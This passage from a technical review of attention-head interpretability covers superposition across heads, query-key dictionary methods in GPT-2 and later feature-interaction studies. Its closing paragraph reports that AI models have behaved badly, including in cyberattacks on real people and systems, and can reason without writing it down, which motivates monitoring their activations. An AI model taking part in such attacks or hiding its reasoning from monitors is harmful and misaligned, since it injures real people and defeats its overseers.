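  4      0   0   0   2   0   0   2   0   2   3
```

For signals 3 and 4, adding the last two rows gives 4 for (3,4), 3 for (3,3) and (4,4), 2 for the other pairs containing a 3 or a 4, and 0 for the rest. For two 3s, the third row counts twice, which gives 6 for (3,3) and 4 for the other pairs with a 3. Averaging the rows would halve every number but wouldn't change which pair scores highest. The entries for repeated pairs must be strictly between 2 and 4, because at 2, two 3s would produce a four-way tie, and at 4, (3,4) would tie with (3,3) and (4,4).

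The matrix has four independent rows, so a head needs at least four dimensions to implement it. Greenspan and Wynroe had reported that one head of dimension 4 or more could solve the task. The commenter concluded that the example was not superposition, because a head of dimension 5 has room for all four signals at right angles, so none of them have to overlap. The example has ten behaviours on two heads only if one treats each pair as a separate skip-trigram, and the commenter argued that one-layer transformers can compute things that no set of skip-trigrams describes. An algorithm spread over two heads may be one that the researcher hasn't understood yet.

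I think that is right about the main version of the model, but the commenter's explanation of why the network used both heads is less convincing. They suggested that each head's limited dimension introduces errors, and that the heads use opposite rankings so that the errors cancel. But a matrix with four rows never needs more than four dimensions, and each head had five. Either head could have done the whole task alone, so the reversed rankings must come from something else about training.

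Wynroe replied late, saying that the post was a first attempt at the subject and used the word "superposition" loosely. Wynroe had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. The reply said a better example was two heads of dimension 1, where the easy solution isn't available and the network has to rely on ranked attention and interference. The post showed dimension 5 only because its plots were easier to read. Wynroe was "a lot less impressed" by the work in retrospect, but still valued the ideas that heads may divide up important tokens by ranking them differently and that a head's output can carry information about tokens it isn't attending to.

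The task doesn't strictly require a ranking, even with heads of dimension 1. Suppose one head of dimension 2 attends evenly to the signals, and its values for tokens 1 to 4 are arrows of equal length at 0°, 40°, 100° and 170°. The average of two arrows points midway between them, so the ten pairs produce ten different directions: 0°, 20°, 40°, 50°, 70°, 85°, 100°, 105°, 135° and 170°. If each output's weights point in the matching direction, the right output always scores highest. Two heads of dimension 1 can do the same, with each supplying one coordinate, though training may still favour rankings. The small dimension does force ten outputs to overlap in a two-dimensional space. That is closer to ordinary superposition of directions, which Greenspan and Wynroe called "bottleneck superposition", than to a shortage of heads.

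They also didn't vary how often the signals appeared, so they couldn't test whether rarer signals lead to more sharing between heads, as they do in ordinary superposition.

### Later toy models

In January 2024 Anthropic's team described a toy model with a built-in shortage of heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which cites Greenspan and Wynroe, starts from five "attentional features", each with its own random attention pattern and OV weights. The network learns to mix the five patterns into two heads, mixes the five sets of OV weights in the same proportions, and tries to reproduce the output of all five. If A_i is a pattern, W_j a set of OV weights, x the residual stream and m_i the two mixing weights for feature i, the output before a final ReLU is

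```
Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i x W_j
```

The terms in which i equals j are intended, and the rest are interference. Some interference is unavoidable because five arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. It does little harm if the patterns and weights are mostly zeros, because the unwanted terms are then usually small. This fits Anthropic's finding that the five arrows formed a geometry much like that of features in ordinary superposition, but that the effect tended to disappear when the OV weights were dense.

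This model avoids the objection to Greenspan and Wynroe's model because it has five behaviours and two heads. But it is given its attention patterns and only has to mix them. A transformer has to compute each pattern from queries and keys, and softmax prevents any weight from being negative. The result shows that sharing heads can be useful, but not that a transformer would learn to share them.

Another group, from the summer 2023 MATS cohort, tried to undo the sharing. In a 2024 post, they thank Wynroe for discussions and introduce the gated attention block, a replacement layer with twice as many heads as the original. Each head has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its attention from one position to another. The group trained the block to reproduce the original layer's output, with a penalty when several heads' gates were open for the same two positions.

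One of their test networks had four heads and five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Four of the skip-trigrams each depended on a single head, while the fifth was spread over all four heads. In the gated version, each skip-trigram had its own head, and removing any combination of the other heads left its prediction intact. The method also worked on two smaller networks, but the group didn't test it on a language model. The method would probably do little to Greenspan and Wynroe's network, because the heads there attend to different positions whenever the two signals differ, so the penalty would seldom apply.

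*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, studies the question in a setting where the researchers know the right computation in advance. They trained transformers on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports that models store such processes in separate subspaces at right angles to one another. The ICML study found that the processes need not be divided among separate heads in the same way, because the task fixes only the sum of what the heads contribute to each subspace. A head may specialise in one process, combine with others to track one, or contribute to several.

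Which of these happens depends partly on how quickly the influence of past tokens fades and on its sign. Suppose a token k steps back should count with weight 0.7^k for one process and (−0.7)^k for another. Attention weights can't be negative, so the second process needs one head for even distances and another, with its output reversed, for odd distances. The first process can use the same two heads with both outputs positive. Each head then serves both processes. As in Greenspan and Wynroe's network, a shortage of heads isn't the cause of the sharing. The study therefore proposes measuring the heads' combined effect on each subspace, which can be clear even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

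### Evidence from language models

In April 2025 Jermyn and colleagues reported tests on an 18-layer language model. They trained multitoken transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output using 100,000 features. Each feature reads from earlier tokens and writes to the current one, using its own weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns to move information between them. For comparison, they trained a version that restricts each feature to one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

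The team called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, which seems about right. A mixture of patterns is more flexible than a single pattern and can include negative weights, so it might fit better even if the model never combines heads that way. The team also trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers. At equal error, one autoencoder covering both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. They took this as significant evidence that some attention features extend across layers, which no method that decomposes one layer at a time could fully capture.

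*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement for attention layers called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which has many heads that each write along a single direction.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
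| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |

Many of the learned heads have recognisable functions. In Llama, three of them together identify the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Lorsa was easier to interpret than sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 automated comparisons on Pythia, harder in 3 and about equal in 15. The version that He and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026 also describes induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

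To see where the learned heads came from, He and colleagues counted how many original Pythia heads were needed to account for 90% of each learned head's output. About half needed only one, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. The main text describes about 25% as spread over multiple heads, which matches the appendix only if "multiple" means three or more.

These figures suggest that spreading is common, but they don't distinguish superposition from duplication. For example, one learned head that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which already do induction. The number of learned heads is also weak evidence that the model has more behaviours than heads, because the researchers chose that number and most of the learned heads were inactive. Lorsa doesn't simplify the QK side much. Groups of heads share a QK circuit, and performance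 fell sharply when the researchers gave these circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had.

The most direct evidence of spreading comes from removing parts of a model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts that can extend across heads. One query part and one key part interact strongly when two tokens are close together. Removing that query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of the layer that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

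The heads involved seem to read mostly different information from those recent tokens, though the evidence is weaker. Each head can carry only a small part of the residual stream, so sharing one attention rule may let the layer copy more than a single head could. This behaviour is real and spread over several heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues prefer not to call it attention head superposition. They reserve that term for layers that spread computations over a smaller number of heads.

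By that stricter standard, the hypothesis is still unconfirmed. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's team suspected some attentional features were spread across heads but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They also doubted that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture something that happens in real heads.

A head that does several unrelated jobs doesn't necessarily share them with other heads. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it had three jobs, later layers would need other neurons to tell which one it was doing. A head can write each job's output in a different direction, which lets later layers tell the jobs apart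 without using other heads.

The ranking mechanism in Greenspan and Wynroe's network may matter more than the label they gave it. Luger and colleagues say they want to know how often real heads attend to one thing if it is present and to another if it isn't. They analyzed one pair of tokens at a time, so they couldn't detect competition among several earlier tokens.

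## The 2024 method for finding which features make a head attend

In the toy network, Greenspan and Wynroe could list how strongly each head attended to each of four signals. But tokens in a language model have many properties, and any of them might raise a head's score. In July 2024, Keith Wynroe and Lee Sharkey published a method for identifying which ones do, in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, and tested it on GPT-2 Small.

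Sparse dictionaries were already popular for splitting activations into features, but attention posed two problems. The first is that an attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. A dictionary trained on queries lists properties of the current token, and one trained on keys lists properties of earlier tokens, but neither shows which query features respond to which key features.

The other problem is that much of the variation in the scores has no effect, because softmax gives every low-scoring token almost no weight. Queries and keys also pick up information from the residual stream that only later layers use. A dictionary trained to reproduce queries and keys exactly would use many of its features to represent both.

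### Matching the attention pattern

For each layer they studied, Wynroe and Sharkey trained two transcoders. Both take the normalised residual stream as input. One outputs the queries of all the layer's heads, and the other outputs their keys. Let f_i be the strengths of the query features at position i, and g_j the strengths of the key features at position j. D_Q and D_K are learned matrices that turn these strengths into queries and keys, and b_Q and b_K are constants:

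```
q̂_i = f_i D_Q + b_Q
k̂_j = g_j D_K + b_K
```

The training doesn't directly compare q̂ and k̂ with the model's own queries and keys, q and k. It compares the attention patterns they produce with the model's true pattern, A. Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, the loss is

```
KL between A and pattern(q̂, k̂)
+ KL between A and pattern(q, k̂)
+ KL between A and pattern(q̂, k)
+ Σ |f|^0.5 + Σ |g|^0.5
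```

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose again that three tokens have scores of 8, 2 and −5. Mistaking the −5 for −1 gives a divergence of about 0.0001, while mistaking the 8 for 3 gives about 0.30. The two mistakes would seem almost equally important if measured by the squared error in the scores, which is 16 for the first and 25 for the second.

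The last line of the loss is the L0.5 penalty, the sum of the square roots of the feature strengths. The penalty is 1 for one feature with a strength of 1, but about 1.41 for two features with a strength of 0.5 each. It therefore favours a few strong features over many weak ones.

The second and third lines prevent the transcoders from learning rotated versions of the real queries and keys, which could happen if they were trained only on the pattern. Rotating a query and a key together doesn't change their dot product. For example, if q is (1, 0) and k is (3, 1), their dot product is 3. Rotating both by 90° gives (0, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is also 3. But the dot product of the rotated query and the original key is 1, so the extra terms would detect the rotation.

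These terms also made training more stable. One of the authors said in reply to a comment that training worked without them, but took longer and gave slightly worse reconstruction. It makes sense that they matter little, since the next step uses only dot products between learned queries and keys, which don't change when both are rotated in the same way.

### Finding the pairs that matter

The next step is to build a table, M, with an entry for every combination of query feature, key feature and head. Each entry is the dot product of the two features' directions in that head. It represents how much the pair adds to the attention score when both features have a strength of 1.

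The largest entries aren't necessarily the most important, because real features rarely have a strength of exactly 1. An entry of 5 adds only 0.1 to the score if the two strengths are 0.1 and 0.2, while an entry of 0.5 adds 6 if they are 4 and 3. Some pairs also never occur together, or occur only in the wrong order, with the key feature after the query feature. Keeping such pairs apart doesn't help the model, and Wynroe and Sharkey suggested that it might even place them close together to save space. So a pair could have a large entry without ever affecting the head's attention on real text.

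They therefore trained a mask over the table, with one number per entry, all starting at 1. For each head, the score became

```
score = acts_Q (M * mask) acts_K
```

where acts_Q and acts_K are the feature strengths f and g, and the asterisk multiplies each entry by its own mask value. The loss was again the KL divergence from the true pattern, now with an L0.5 penalty on the mask. Entries that don't help to reproduce the pattern shrink to zero, and the ones that remain show which query features interact with which key features in each head.

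The formula leaves out the term that combines the key features with the constant b_Q. A commenter asked why the method needed this term. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which expands scores in the same way for ordinary SAEs, suggests an answer. The full sum contains the feature pairs, the query features with b_K, the key features with b_Q, and the product of the two constants. Only the feature pairs and the key features with b_Q vary from one earlier token to another. The rest add the same amount to every token's score, so softmax cancels them.

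### Results on GPT-2 Small

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from 0, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Between 14 and 20 features per dictionary were active on an average token. The full table for a layer had 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. The last factor is the number of heads, though the post gives it as d_head, the dimension of a head, which is 64. The mask kept only 25,000 to 51,000 entries, removing more than 99.9%.

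Most of that reduction came from dead features, which had stopped activating during training. By the authors' estimate, 80–95% of the features in each dictionary died. The last column here multiplies the live features by the 12 heads:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries between live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,472 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,304 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,509,840 |

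Dead features thus account for about 98–99% of every table, and masking those entries loses nothing. The post acknowledges this in a footnote and says that the mask still removed 80–90% of the entries between live features, though its own counts imply roughly 89–98%. Even so, the mask left each head with an average of 2,000 to 4,000 feature pairs, far too many for a person to check one by one.

Replacing GPT-2's attention patterns with reconstructed ones recovered almost all the performance the model loses when the patterns are set to zero. This isn't a very demanding test, because removing the patterns harms the model less than removing other components does. The reconstructions were slightly less accurate where a head spreads its attention more evenly.

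The small number of live features could mean that attention uses only a small part of what the residual stream contains. It could also mean that the training was poor, since the authors hadn't tried the usual technique for reviving dead features. The number of live features hardly changed with dictionary size or learning rate, which normally affect it a lot, and this favours the first explanation.

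In the comments, one author gave further evidence. They had briefly trained dictionaries to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves, and needed about 16,000 features to get comparably good patterns, nearly seven times as many as the dictionaries in the post had. They hadn't tuned this alternative carefully either, so the true difference may be smaller, but only a large improvement would close it.

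### What the features respond to

Wynroe and Sharkey tested the method on indirect object identification, a behaviour that other researchers had already explained. Given "When Tom and Anna left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", the model should predict "Anna". Head 0 in layer 10 is a name mover, which attends to names and makes them more likely as the next word. Head 7 in the same layer is a copy-suppression head, which makes the words it attends to less likely.

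In both heads, the most active feature pair combined a query feature that responds to prepositions and conjunctions with a key feature that responds to names, most strongly to the last token of a multi-token name. Another query feature, which responds to titles that a name should follow, also interacted strongly with the name feature. Head 0 attended to names more strongly for some of these query features than for others. Wynroe and Sharkey thought this might explain why GPT-2 has several name movers that seem redundant, since different heads may specialise in different reasons for attending to a name.

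That is plausible, and the method found the name features without being told to look for names. But the authors interpreted features from the texts that activated them most, an approach they warned can easily produce false positives, especially for pairs. They did not report removing the name feature to see whether the heads stopped attending to names. They also sampled features at random, and found one pair that linked prompts to subscribe or follow with words about what the reader would be subscribing to, and another that linked months with numbers that could be the day. Most of the sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs remained opaque.

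The table was most useful for a query feature that was active on a large share of tokens. The texts that activated it most had nothing obvious in common. But in several heads, one of its strongest partners in the table was a key feature active only on the special token at the start of a text. The query feature seems to make heads attend to that token.

This makes sense because attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Attending to the first token is a way to switch it off. Heads may need to be off much of the time, which would explain why the feature is so common. Researchers already knew that heads often attend to the first token by default, and the result suggests that features of the current token, as well as fixed biases, contribute to this.

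*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes the kind of intervention that could test this. In a head of a 12-layer model, one query-key pair lowered the first token's score and raised the scores of most later tokens. When the researchers intervened on the pair, attention shifted to the first token, with one weight changing by 0.775. This shows that a single pair can determine whether a head attends to the first token, but not how common such pairs are, because it was the clearest response among 2,160 combinations of head, pair and prompt.

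### Scaling, position and the OV circuit

The method's largest practical limitation is the size of the table. Doubling both dictionaries quadruples the number of entries, and dictionaries of 16,000 features each would require about 3 billion entries per layer. Removing the dead features first would reduce layer 6 from 69 million entries to under 500,000. That helps only if larger models also need few live features, and Wynroe and Sharkey studied only three layers of one small model.

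A commenter worried that the features might mix a token's meaning with its position, which would make them harder to interpret. They suggested measuring how much of each feature's variation is explained by position. Values near 0% or 100% would mean the dictionary had separated the two. Another commenter pointed out that heads may depend on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. They proposed running the model twice with different position offsets and training the dictionaries to ignore the difference. Distance could then be a separate part of the score.

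Another commenter proposed decomposing the OV circuit too, by training SAEs before and after the attention layer, then multiplying their directions through W_V and W_O to see which input features produce which output features. An author agreed that this would be easier than decomposing the QK circuit, since it involves no product of two tokens and no softmax, but expected that combining the two decompositions into an account of the whole layer would be the difficult part.

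### Explaining what heads write and why they attend

Shortly before Wynroe and Sharkey's post, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied the other half of the problem, what attention layers write, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained SAEs on these outputs in models of up to 2 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs recovered between 76% and 99% of the performance lost by removing a layer's output, depending on the layer.

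Kissane and colleagues also found evidence that the two apparently redundant induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small respond to different contexts. They took texts in which at least two tokens before the predicted word had appeared together earlier, then changed the earlier passage so that only one still matched. The first head's average attention to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's was still 0.43. This supports the general idea behind Wynroe and Sharkey's explanation of the name movers, and it doesn't depend on interpreting features.

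In the name task, they used their SAEs to show how GPT-2 keeps track of which name is repeated. The relevant features indicate whether that name first appeared before or after "and". When they changed the names and their positions while preserving that relation, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, but it kept 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside". In the paper, they thank Wynroe, who had independently made related observations about this circuit.

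Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention scores in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, expanded each score into contributions from feature pairs, biases and reconstruction error, and sorted these by size. They considered only the features active at the two positions in a given text, rather than building a table of all possible pairs. Each contribution includes how strongly the two features are active, which avoids the problem with raw table entries.

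In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally, and the model has to predict the name after a later "Aunt". The relevant heads match features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of about 3–10% of the model's heads, the model began to predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

In another example, the model answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. These interventions are stronger evidence than the texts that activate a feature, because they show that the feature affects what the model does.

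Kamath and colleagues also measured how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head. This partly solves the problem of combining the QK and OV circuits, since it shows what a head's attention does as well as what caused it. But their method explains scores, and a token's share of attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. Researchers still have to look through the other positions by hand to find out why a head didn't attend to them. Wynroe and Sharkey's method accounts for this competition between tokens during training by comparing patterns after softmax, though its table doesn't show which tokens competed in a particular text. Kamath and colleagues also left the role of position in their induction example for later.

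Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, cite Wynroe and Sharkey's learned mask and contrast it with their own approach, which needs neither a dictionary nor any training. It starts from a property that the researchers choose, such as whether two tokens concern the same category. They multiply each query by keys that match it and average the results, do the same for keys that don't match, and subtract one average from the other. If everything else is equal, the difference isolates the directions in which the head compares that property:

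```
ΔC = average(qᵀk | match) − average(qᵀk | no match)
```

Here q and k are rows of numbers, so each product is a matrix rather than a single score. In Llama 3.1-8B, categories such as fruits and animals each needed one direction. Swapping the relevant parts of two keys moved attention from one category to another, but not all of it, so the heads must use other features too. In prompts that place objects in boxes and then ask where one of them is, the object's identity took up nine or ten directions. A table of feature pairs would have to split such a property among many entries. A researcher using this method has to know what to look for, whereas Wynroe and Sharkey's method can find features nobody had thought of.

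In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model itself to make its attention easier to explain. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens and fine-tune the model to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction error close to the original. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. In a copying task, the number of heads needed to explain 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer fell from 61 to 9.

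A GPT-2 head in this version uses far fewer than one connection per token on average, so it must often read nothing. This fits the idea that heads need a way to switch off, but it is weak evidence about the original GPT-2 because the fine-tuning rewarded closed gates. The method mainly reduces the number of connections that need explaining. Draye and colleagues still had to trace which features influenced the queries and keys to find out why the remaining connections were active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for fine-tuning as the approach's main drawback. An explanation of the fine-tuned model may also not apply to the original, even if both make similar predictions.

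Explanations of individual texts can also miss the rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, their tool for examining heads across many texts, to study the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year. The feature pairs suggested that the head covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

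Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" that seemed irrelevant. Feature pairs showed that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. In a separate test with 185 sentences, each listing five cities with one in the wrong country, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. The head seems to suppress attention between things that belong together, though the researchers thought this was only part of what it does.

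Luger and colleagues doubt that a sum of one-dimensional parts can approximate every head well. If they are right, even a much better trained version of Wynroe and Sharkey's table would describe some behaviours in fragments.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses more on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

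Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have behaved badly, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about what they are doing. This makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly.
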